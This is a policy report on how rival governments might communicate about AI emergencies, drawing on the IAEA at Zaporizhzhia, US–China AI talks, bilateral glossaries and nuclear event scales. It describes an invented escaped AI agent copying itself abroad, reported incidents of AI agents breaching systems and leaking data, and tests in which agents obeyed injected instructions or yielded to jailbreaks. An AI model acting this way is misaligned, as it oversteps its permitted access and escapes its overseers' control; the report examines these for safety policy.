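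In the most recent outage, the Zaporizhzhia plant lost its last power line on 25 November 2026, reportedly because of military activity. By the next day the IAEA was discussing a truce with Russia and Ukraine, according to Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026). The truce began on 5 December. It was the ninth the agency had arranged, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026). The plant relied on its generators for eleven days until outside power returned, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026).

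All four links held here, within narrow limits. The agency had inspected Ukraine's nuclear material for decades, and both countries remained members after the war began. Each side believed Grossi's account of where and when the other would stop shooting, and each gave the necessary orders. World Nuclear News' *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that Grossi told the agency's board in September 2026, during the seventh truce, that both sides had "engaged constructively".

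It is harder to say what the agency has prevented. There has been no major release of radiation, but the reactors have cooled during years of shutdown, which gives operators more time when the power fails. Engineers also restored power after the early outages without truces arranged by the agency. The best evidence that the agency helped is probably from the month-long outage that began in September 2025, when repairs went ahead only after it had arranged its first local ceasefire.

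The agency hasn't made the plant safe. The plant lost outside power ten times in the first three and a half years of the war, up to September 2025, and another 18 times by November 2026. Its diesel supply is also precarious. On 1 December the plant told the agency that it had received 100 tonnes, reportedly its first delivery since March. The experts' presence didn't prevent drones from hitting the site in April 2024, or the loss of the plant's main source of cooling water when the Kakhovka dam collapsed in 2023.

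Russia and Ukraine routinely accuse each other of endangering the plant, but the agency's experts usually report the damage without naming the attacker. This probably helps the agency stay acceptable to both sides. In the invented emergency, a similar body could tell State B how the escaped AI agent spreads and how to block it. But it might be unable to say whether State A meant this to happen, which is what B's ministers most want to know by noon.

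### Two other emergencies

On 23 October 2022 Russia's defence minister telephoned several Western counterparts and alleged that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material. Western governments feared that Russia was inventing a pretext for escalation. Ukraine invited the IAEA to inspect, and on 3 November the agency reported that its inspectors had visited three sites and found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. The agency could check a dangerous accusation in eleven days because routine inspections had given it the staff, the instruments and a record of what should be at the sites. It is unclear whether the result changed anyone's decision, since Western governments had already rejected the claim.

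That December, coolant leaked from the docked Soyuz capsule that was supposed to take two Russians and an American home from the space station. American and Russian engineers assessed the damage together, relying on each other's data with lives at stake. They moved the American's seat to an American capsule in case the crew had to evacuate, and Russia sent up an empty Soyuz as a replacement. But both agencies thought a tiny meteoroid had probably caused the leak, so neither had to decide whether the other was lying about its intentions.

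There is no comparable public record of ordinary academic ties helping in the war. Physicists may have passed on useful messages that nobody has disclosed, but governments had embassies, intelligence services and military telephone lines for that.

### The argument over cutting ties

People who favour cutting ties want to put pressure on Russia and show solidarity with Ukraine. Ukrainian scientists had reason to object to sharing projects with institutions that supported the invasion. *Science vs Propaganda* (2024) cites a letter from Russian university heads backing the war, and describes how papers and editorial boards list institutions in occupied Ukrainian territory as Russian. On this view, normal cooperation helps Moscow make the annexations look legitimate. Some research also has military uses. The Atlantic Council's *Sanctioning Putin's Ukraine War*, which favours keeping early-stage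 research open, warns that a working quantum computer would need little further development to break codes.

Opponents reply that the sanctions hurt the wrong people. A Russian scientist quoted in *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023) describes blocked computing accounts and growing distance between colleagues who had spent decades building experiments together. The scientist adds that some of those affected will lead Russian and Belarusian science in 10 to 15 years. The Atlantic Council article notes that hundreds of Russian scientists signed a petition against the war. It also argues that the Soviet Union would have had no dissident like Andrei Sakharov if the West had shut Soviet scientists out. Sakharov doesn't fit this argument well, since he reached his views on missile defence without going to Pugwash, and Western colleagues later supported him partly by boycotting exchanges.

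Solidarity with Ukraine has value whether or not it changes Russian policy, and there is little sign that scientific sanctions have changed it. But the harm from losing scientific contacts will become clear only if someone needs them. Rebuilding them could be slow. The American and Soviet academies took about five years to resume the seminars they suspended in 1980.

As a compromise, many governments cut links between institutions but let individual scientists continue to collaborate. This spares scientists who oppose the war, but it removes the contacts that would matter most in a crisis, those with access to officials. Even private contact may be risky. In 2024 a Russian court sentenced Anatoly Maslov, a specialist in hypersonic flight, to 14 years in prison for treason. A physicist in Moscow may still be free to email a friend in Hamburg, but has no official standing to pass on a warning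 and may well be afraid to try.

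## What technical contact on AI do the United States and China have now?

Official contact on AI between the United States and China is recent. The two governments held one round of talks in Geneva in May 2024 and the next more than two years later. During 2026 they agreed to talk regularly and to warn each other of AI incidents. Scientists from the two countries have met more often than officials have, and have produced more in writing.

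### From Beijing to New York

President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two delegations were discussing AI "guardrails" and would set up a protocol on best practices, meant to stop non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent thought Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead in AI (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

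Accounts differ on what the leaders settled in May. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a report from CISS, a Tsinghua University centre, states that they agreed to launch a dialogue between the governments. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) says they discussed the idea but didn't formalise it. Nothing followed for four months, though in July unnamed sources told Reuters that officials would meet in September, before Xi's visit to the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

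Relations over AI got worse while they waited. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by harvesting their output, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the accusation groundless. Twelve days later Bessent still met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York.

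There, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), China's state news agency reported only that the two had discussed issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks and that Beijing didn't immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Bessent later said the talks had covered AI agents that nobody controls and groups that might use AI for cyber or biological attacks.

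### The September agreement

Beijing accepted within a week. At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own summary. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two side by side, and they match closely. In both, the governments announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The Americans also call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

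The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI through the dialogue "and other channels", but maintained that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

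*U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), published on 3 October, reports that Bessent told an interviewer he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. Both governments had already announced one by then, so Bessent may have recorded the interview before the summit.

### Did the November exchange happen?

In a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account so far. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the incident channel would let either government alert the other quickly. He also expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance these efforts, according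 to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

China's own summary of the September agreement doesn't mention testing practices, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* points out. For now, only one side expects an exchange of testing methods.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They were warm in public, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

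There is no public sign that officials held the promised exchange. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments still hadn't announced a date for it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries Reuters' account of the CNBC interview, lists the military agreement among the trip's achievements but mentions no session of the AI dialogue. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. That would formally keep the promise, but the presidents also had a trade war to discuss and are unlikely to have worked out technical details such as how an engineer should report an escaped agent. They are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

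### What the incident channel still lacks

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted in September that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what a notification would contain. By November the governments still hadn't said, nor had they said who would staff the channel or what the side receiving an alert should do next. Bessent's speech that month gave no starting date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

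Events in 2026 show how hard it will be to set the threshold. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. In July, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Moonshot AI's model Kimi also sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic.

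A rule that covers only attacks on power stations and hospitals would leave out all three. But the July hack began much like the invented emergency, with agents acting on their own against somebody else's computers, and an hour into such an event nobody knows how far it will go. A rule broad enough to catch it early would produce many calls about accidents that turn out to be minor. Those calls would give the staff practice, but a government may not want to tell its main rival about every embarrassing failure at its leading companies.

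The Kimi case is the most instructive of the three because it crossed the border between the two rivals. The data went to Anthropic, so the American who could have explained what had arrived was probably a company employee. Lim and Kok list the absence of companies as a gap in the arrangement. If the US government has to find the right engineer, get permission from the company's lawyers and then pass a summary to Beijing, the process will take much of the morning.

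Bessent and He are economic officials. Either could get a message to his president within the hour, which no scientist in the Cold War cases could be sure of doing, so the fourth link (the government acts) is stronger here than in most of the historical cases. But neither is likely to know whether an AI agent needs to contact a server to keep running, and the public record doesn't show that the specialists who would know have met each other through the official talks. The official dialogue has acquainted two senior politicians, but it has done very little to create the ties and shared terms (the first link) that would help engineers.

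Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, sees the proposal more favourably. He told Lim and Kok that the mechanism doesn't require strategic trust first, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. He thinks named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help the two sides establish facts and clarify intentions early in a crisis. The two governments have not yet announced any of these.

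China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" and said it would pursue follow-up work through the same mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A quarrel over tariffs could therefore halt the AI talks too. The September summit extended the trade truce by only two months.

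But both governments badly want the trade talks, in which they are negotiating tariff cuts on roughly $30 billion of goods in each direction. If scientific ties with Russia survived mainly where ending them would have hurt the people making the decision, then attaching AI talks to trade talks may protect them better than a separate committee of experts would. The arrangement has held so far. The New York meeting went ahead after the accusations of copying, and the Shenzhen meeting took place three days after Washington tightened its controls on chips. These were ordinary disputes, though, and China answered test calls on the military hotline for years before it declined a call during a real crisis.

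Nobody has reported using the new channel, so there is nothing yet to say about whether a warning sent through it would be believed.

### What the scientists have produced

Unofficial contact has gone on longer. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue brought together former officials, retired military officers and academics. Its early leaders were John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Three other efforts involve more people who build or study AI systems.

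| Contact | Dates and participants | Product | What someone could use in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Twelve rounds since October 2019; former officials, officers and academics | Proposals on military AI and work on a shared glossary | Long acquaintance with people who know how each government works |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | First four meetings, October 2023 to July 2025; leading computer scientists from China and the West | Joint statements, including a list of "red lines" | Agreement on some events that should alarm everyone |
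| Singapore Consensus | Conference in April 2025; more than 100 participants from 11 countries | A list of research priorities | Knowledge of who works on what |
| International AI Safety Report | First full edition in January 2025; an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | A common summary of the evidence on AI risks | A shared description of how AI systems can fail |

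The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the contact most relevant to the invented emergency. Their participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, China's most decorated computer scientist. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. State A's agent crosses that line when it starts copying itself to machines abroad. A government looking for a threshold could use this one, which prominent scientists on both sides have already agreed to in writing.

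At their third meeting, in Venice that September, they went further and proposed that national AI safety authorities agree on incident reporting and emergency plans. Two years later Washington and Beijing announced an incident channel. There is no public evidence that the proposal led to the channel. In the interview that Brown reported, Bessent explained the channel differently, saying that the Chinese hadn't realised how powerful their own openly available models were, and that the Kimi incident helped to change their minds. His account sounds more like Chernobyl, where an accident produced the agreement, than like Pugwash. The scientists may have made the idea familiar, as scientists perhaps did with missile defence, but many think-tank papers may have done so too.

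The Singapore Consensus covers research that rivals can share with less worry. It sorts this research into three kinds: assessing the risks of a system, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of them once they are in use. It argues that competitors have a common interest in some of this work, because a safety method that one of them keeps secret cannot prevent an accident at another. Bengio and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who has advised the Chinese government on AI rules, helped write it. Staff from several leading American AI companies also took part in the conference that produced it, which partly fills the gap left by the official talks.

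The International AI Safety Report is the only one of the four that governments set up. Bengio chairs it, and China's nominee to the advisory panel for the first edition was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The report makes no policy recommendations. It would be modestly useful in a crisis, because officials in Beijing and Washington could open the same chapter on loss of control and know that a nominee from each country had commented on it.

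These contacts have done well on the first link and reasonably well on the second. They continued through export controls, accusations of theft and a trade war. A Chinese scientist who learned of an escaped AI agent would have an American to call, and the American would probably answer. The result of the call is much less certain, since perhaps neither scientist would have seen the company's logs. A computer scientist in California who reported that a respected friend in Beijing thought the escape was an accident would be in roughly the position Aubrac was in with Hanoi, as an honest messenger with no control over the sender. No one has described a member of these groups passing on an urgent warning about an AI system.

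### How joint testing works

Engineers learn more about each other's methods by examining the same system than by drafting a statement. The best examples of such joint work come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union formed in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China.

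For the network's first trial, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that the American company Meta had published for anyone to download. They measured its academic knowledge, its command of several languages and how often it made things up when summarising text. They found that small differences in method could change the results, as could techniques for making a large model cheaper to run.

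For example, suppose two teams each put the same 200 dangerous requests to a model. It answers 10 of them in full. In another 30 cases, it says it can't help but then gives general information that a criminal might find useful. One team counts those 30 as refusals and reports a failure rate of 5%. The other counts them as failures and reports 20%. Both teams are competent and honest, but a minister who saw only the two figures might well suspect one of them of lying.

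A second exercise, whose results came out in June 2025, tried to deal with such problems across languages. Singapore led it, and teams tested two models, the French company Mistral's Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, among them Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. It went roughly like this:

1. The teams agreed on five things to test: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and resistance to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.
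2. They translated a common set of prompts, more than 6,000 in all, so that each language got comparable questions.
3. They put the prompts to both models and had another AI model grade the answers as acceptable or not.
4. People who spoke the language graded answers too, and the teams compared the two sets of marks.

The safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, and the models had the most trouble resisting jailbreaks. Human and automatic graders disagreed often enough that the teams thought people still had to check the grading. Some of the difficulty came from the instructions, because a rule about what counts as a refusal that seems obvious in English may not fit an answer that refuses in one language and continues in another.

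A third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to AI agents and tested whether they would leak data, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Agents are harder to grade because an agent that does no harm may have behaved well or may just have failed to work the software. To tell which, testers have to read through what it did step by step.

China did not take part in any of the three, so the network tested models in Mandarin without a Chinese government team. In February 2025, China announced its own counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

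The exercises are therefore evidence about friendly states, and they do not show whether such ties would survive a crisis between rivals. They do show how engineers arrive at shared terms. Two engineers who have spent an afternoon arguing over whether answer number 43 is a refusal will know how the other uses the word. State B's engineers would need to understand "contained" equally well when a caller used it to describe an agent.

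Bessent described much less than this in November. Governments can exchange best practices by handing each other documents, but two teams that read the same document could still report 5% and 20%. EconoTimes quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings suggesting that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. Joint tests on models that anyone can download would fit that description because neither side would have to hand over a secret model, though each would reveal something about how it tests.

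### Testing a rival's models alone

The US government does test Chinese models, but on its own. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American member of the network, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so the center ran them on its own computers and didn't need the company's help.

Testers compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one set of tests, they hid an attacker's instructions in the material an AI agent had to work on. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey those instructions. When the testers used a common jailbreaking method, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The Commerce Department presented the results as a reason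 not to rely on Chinese AI.

The results may well be right, but no Chinese engineer had a chance to question the prompts or the grading, and the department that published the results also promotes American technology. An evaluation like this doesn't help people on the two sides get to know each other or agree on terms, so it contributes nothing to the first link. Beijing could also reasonably see it as part of the competition.

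It could still help in an emergency, even without trust. If an agent built on a DeepSeek model escaped in China and reached American hospitals, the center's staff would already have run similar models and seen them fail. They could test a Chinese caller's explanation on their own copy within hours. Chinese engineers would have more difficulty if the agent were American, because the strongest American models can't be downloaded. They could send prompts to such a model over the internet where its owner allowed it, but they couldn't examine a copy's internals. They would have to rely on the caller for much of what they needed to know quickly.

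## Can experts from rival states agree on what AI safety terms mean?

The channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both. SI stands for "super intelligence", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi both agreed to use the term.

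The difference hardly affects the agreement, since each government knows what the other means, but it could matter on an incident form. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" (SI) for a system far more capable than people, so a cautious official might decide that an ordinary agent that escaped from a test was not an "SI incident" and didn't need reporting. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), Chinese experts also used "SI" for swarm intelligence, in which many simple units cooperate on a task.

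"Incident" is a bigger problem, because neither government has defined it.

### Words that don't match

In English, "safety" is mostly about accidents and "security" is mostly about deliberate harm. Mandarin normally uses one word, *anquan*, for both. When American and Chinese scientists published a "nuclear security" glossary in 2008, its Chinese title used *anquan*, and the Chinese catalogue filed it under safety technology. Nuclear specialists often use a second word, *anbao*, for security, and it appears in the Chinese name of the training centre in Fangshan. AI specialists have no equally settled pair of terms. China's AI Safety Governance Framework uses *anquan* for risks that range from systems escaping human control to terrorists learning how to build weapons.

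An American and a Chinese glossary define "loss of control" differently. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue use the term when people can't "direct or oversee" an AI system. Li Qiang, a Chinese specialist in military law, found no established Chinese definition and proposed one in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li counts a system as out of control if it doesn't pursue the goals people intended, or if people can't effectively oversee it and intervene. An agent that ignores its instructions but stops when an engineer switches it off would meet Li's definition but probably not the American one. Li also includes the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which Americans would usually call misuse.

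Three other terms have no settled equivalents, and the American glossary doesn't define any of them:

- "Incident" usually becomes *shijian*, which can mean any event, harmful or not.
- "Frontier model" usually means one of the most capable models of the moment, so the list changes every few months. It also has political overtones. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, argues that the term puts Silicon Valley's systems at the centre of the discussion.
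- "Red line", in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, means something no AI system should do. Diplomats use it for an act that will bring retaliation, and Chinese planners use it for legal limits, such as the minimum area of farmland.

### One notice, two readings

Suppose an American official sends Beijing this notice, and a duty officer there translates it in a hurry:

1. AI safety incident at an American company, found at 02:00.
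2. Loss of control of one agent.
3. Copies are running in both countries.
4. We advise you to block the server named below.

The American uses "safety incident" to mean an accident and "loss of control" to mean that nobody can stop the agent. But "safety incident" translates as *anquan shijian*, which is also the ordinary Chinese term for a security incident. And a reader who follows the first half of Li's definition may take "loss of control" to mean only that the agent disobeyed.

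Now suppose the two governments have already agreed on both terms. They define a safety incident as an event nobody intended, and they use a different Chinese word for deliberate acts. Loss of control means the operator has tried to stop the system and failed.

| Line | Possible reading before | Reading after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone may have broken into an American company | There has been an accident at an American company |
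| 2 | An agent disobeyed its instructions | The company tried to stop the agent and couldn't |
| 3 | The Americans are letting copies run in China | The Americans can't stop the copies in China |
| 4 | The Americans want China to cut a connection, for reasons of their own | Blocking the server may work where the company's own efforts failed |

The agreed definitions save time, but Beijing still has to decide whether to believe the message.

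### Glossaries that rivals have written before

The *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008) was a joint project of the US National Academy of Sciences and a Chinese group of arms control scientists. The two groups had been meeting for almost 20 years and still found that they understood some terms differently, which suggests that acquaintance alone doesn't produce a shared vocabulary. They took up the idea of a glossary in April 2006, worked mostly by email, and settled on a list of about 1,000 terms in November 2007. According to the glossary, Ming-Shih Lu, a retired scientist from Brookhaven National Laboratory, and Tian Dongfeng of China's weapons academy led the two teams.

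Most of the 1,000 terms only needed a translation, and the teams had planned to define only about 100. They wrote a common definition when a term had one meaning in one language and several possible meanings in the other. If people used the same words differently within one language, the teams listed the variants.

Hu Side guided the Chinese work on the glossary, and Qian Shaojun led the Chinese review. In 2004 they had failed to get the word "beneficial" into an American letter about the laboratories' cooperation. They probably did better with the glossary because defining a nuclear term didn't require either government to admit anything about its past.

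The National Academies credit this work with leading to a glossary by the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Their governments formed a working group in 2011, and China coordinated it from 2012. In April 2015 the P5 Working Group published the first edition, *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2015), in English, Chinese, French and Russian. The five states decided in January 2019 to start a second phase, according to the foreword of the group's *Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022). They submitted that edition to a treaty conference in a paper dated 31 December 2021.

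Less than eight weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and President Putin soon ordered his nuclear forces onto a higher alert. Western governments easily understood his words, but no glossary could help them work out whether he meant them.

American and Russian experts tried something similar for cyberspace. In April 2011 the EastWest Institute, a New York think tank, and Moscow State University published 20 agreed definitions, including "cyber attack" and "cyber war", from a project led by Karl Rauscher and Valery Yaschenko. A second edition in 2014 added 20 more. The Russians preferred to talk about "information security", which can include protecting a society from hostile ideas, while the Americans wanted to discuss networks and computers. The experts made progress by defining only the cyber terms, which left the larger disagreement unresolved. There is little sign that either government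 adopted the definitions. In October 2016 the American government used an official channel for cyber incidents to warn Russia against interfering in the American election, and the dispute that followed was not about definitions.

### Two glossaries side by side

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams began work on AI terms because they kept struggling to understand each other precisely. In Munich on 18 February 2024, they discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They chose to compare the definitions each government's agencies had published instead of writing shared definitions, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

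The resulting pair of glossaries came out that August, and the Chinese one covered 26 terms. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risks at another meeting in Munich in February 2025, and each defined nine of them. The Americans added another term in January 2026.

Comparing the two shows where officials might misunderstand each other. For the Americans, "meaningful human control" of a weapon requires operators who make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and have been properly trained on a tested weapon. The Chinese experts note that this isn't an official military term in China, and take it to mean that a person confirms critical steps, such as checking the target before a strike. An officer who approves each strike without understanding the weapon would meet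 the Chinese description but not the American one.

The experts' dialogue may well have helped Presidents Biden and Xi agree in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the published glossary probably contributed little. The experts had reached the same view by April 2024, four months before they published any definitions. At an event published as Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), however, Andrew Forrest, whose foundation paid for much of the dialogue, traced the presidents' agreement to the glossary.

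The glossaries would be less useful in the hypothetical emergency. The closest American entry is for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which covers cases where governments can't tell whether another side's escalation is intentional. But the entry applies to military systems, and State A's agent escaped from a company.

### Terms in the standards bodies

Engineers have also agreed on definitions through the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Their joint committee on AI, which includes the United States and China, published a standard on AI concepts and terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022. China issued a national standard on AI terms the same year, and the Chinese half of the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary takes several definitions from that national standard. The Chinese experts cite the international standard for the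 stages in an AI system's life.

An American and a Chinese engineer who both follow these standards should mean much the same thing by "machine learning" or "neural network". But engineers wrote the standards mainly for building and selling ordinary systems, so a duty officer couldn't use them to decide whether an AI's escape is serious enough to call Beijing.

### Putting a number on an emergency

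Nuclear regulators rate the seriousness of events from 0 to 7 on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. Level 0 events have no safety significance, levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl was rated 7, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 was rated 5.

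A rating depends on three things: harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers and controls inside a plant, and how far the safeguards failed. So an event can get a rating even if no radiation escaped. An AI scale would also need to count failed safeguards, because an agent that gets past most of them is worth knowing about even if it hurts nobody.

The nuclear scale has limits as a model. Its designers meant it to tell the public how serious an event is, and emergency teams are supposed to act on other criteria. Each country also rates its own accidents, usually before it knows much. Japan rated Fukushima a 4 on 12 March 2011, a 5 six days later, and a 7 a month after the accident began. The scale also isn't meant for deliberate attacks. If State A called its escaped agent a level 4, B would learn how serious A thought the escape was, but the rating would be based on the assumption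 that it was an accident.

No comparable scale for AI has American and Chinese backing. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the governments to establish a way of defining urgent safety concerns. In the meantime, officials might use one of several existing schemes, including two that their governments wrote for cyberattacks:

| Scheme | Levels | How it might treat the invented emergency |
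|---|---|---|
| OECD's definitions for AI, 2024 | Hazard, incident and disaster, with "serious" versions of the first two | A hazard until the agent causes harm, then an incident |
| California's law on frontier models, 2025 | One category, "critical safety incident" | Possibly outside the category until someone is injured |
| American scale for cyber incidents | 0 to 5, with 5 the worst | Probably 3 or 4 |
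| Chinese scale for cybersecurity incidents | I to IV, with I the worst | Depends largely on how many people lose services |

The American and Chinese scales for cyber incidents run in opposite directions. If an American official reported a minor event as "level 1", a Chinese official could take it for a national emergency. The two governments could fix this quickly, but only if someone noticed the difference before the first call.

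Even within one country, the same word can have very different meanings. California's law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The American experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue reserve the word for an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population or make half its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. In the United States, 20% is almost 70 million people. If Washington warned Beijing of a "catastrophic" risk, Beijing would need to know which definition Washington was using.

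### Agreement on words, disagreement on interests

Critics doubt that clearer terms would settle much, because governments choose definitions that suit them. Dong argues that states compete over how to define AI risk. American officials talk about frontier models, which makes American companies essential partners in controlling the danger. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which supports its case for a larger say in the rules.

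China and the United States, for example, define autonomous weapons differently. China calls such a weapon unacceptable only if it has at least five features, including that nobody can stop it once it starts and that it kills indiscriminately. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so China could agree to a ban without giving up much. The American definition covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator can override it. A treaty that banned "unacceptable autonomous weapons" might be easy to sign and still leave most weapons that meet the American definition legal.

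Leaders can also agree on a phrase because it is vague. Trump and Xi endorsed "strategic stability" in May 2026, but their governments define it differently, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned days after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Agreeing on a definition of "incident" would not reconcile that position with China's preference for the United Nations.

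Dong, who worked on the Chinese glossary, still defends the effort. At the Brookings event, Dong said that the point was to understand why the two sides define terms differently, and that arguing over "meaningful human control" had revealed different assumptions about technology and security. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue for Brookings, found it especially useful that each team wrote down early on how it thought AI systems could fail. Each team could then see that the other understood the dangers. This weakened the domestic argument that safeguards should be skimped on because a reckless rival would skimp on them too.

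These are the participants' own accounts, and what they learned may not reach the people who would need it. The 14 members of the Chinese glossary group came from universities and military academies, and none came from an AI company. Whoever translates the first incident notice will probably have at most a copy of the glossary, without having taken part in the months of argument that produced it.

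Governments' interests also make some terms harder to agree on than others. Rival governments may never agree on which AI risks are greatest, because the answer influences who should control the technology. Whether a company has tried and failed to stop an AI agent is a narrower question. Either government might lie about the answer in a crisis, but neither has much reason in calm times to resist defining its terms.

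## Could the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement be a model for AI incidents?

The American navy secretary and the head of the Soviet navy signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It set rules for encounters between the two countries' ships and aircraft on or over the high seas, and gave the navies a direct way to complain when the rules were broken. The navies kept using it through some of the worst years of the Cold War, which makes it an obvious model for rivals worried about AI accidents.

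### A game of chicken

In the 1960s the Soviet navy began following American ships across the world's oceans. Soviet crews aimed weapons at aircraft carriers, shone blinding searchlights at them and got in their way during flight operations, while American jets flew low over Soviet ships. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996) quotes Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later commanded the US Navy, calling it "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken".

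On 10 May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with a Soviet destroyer in the Sea of Japan, and the next day a different Soviet destroyer hit the *Walker*. Gerald Ford, the House Republican leader, wanted the government to consider letting the navy open fire in such cases. In April 1968 President Johnson's administration instead proposed talks. Moscow ignored the offer for two and a half years, even though one of its bombers crashed beside an American carrier in May 1968, killing the bomber's crew.

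Nobody knows exactly why the Soviet government accepted in November 1970. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, think the main reason was probably fear that a collision between large fleets would escalate. The Soviet Union had also begun using ships and aircraft to spy on American forces, much as the Americans spied on Soviet forces, so both sides had something to lose from harassment. Relations between the two countries were improving too.

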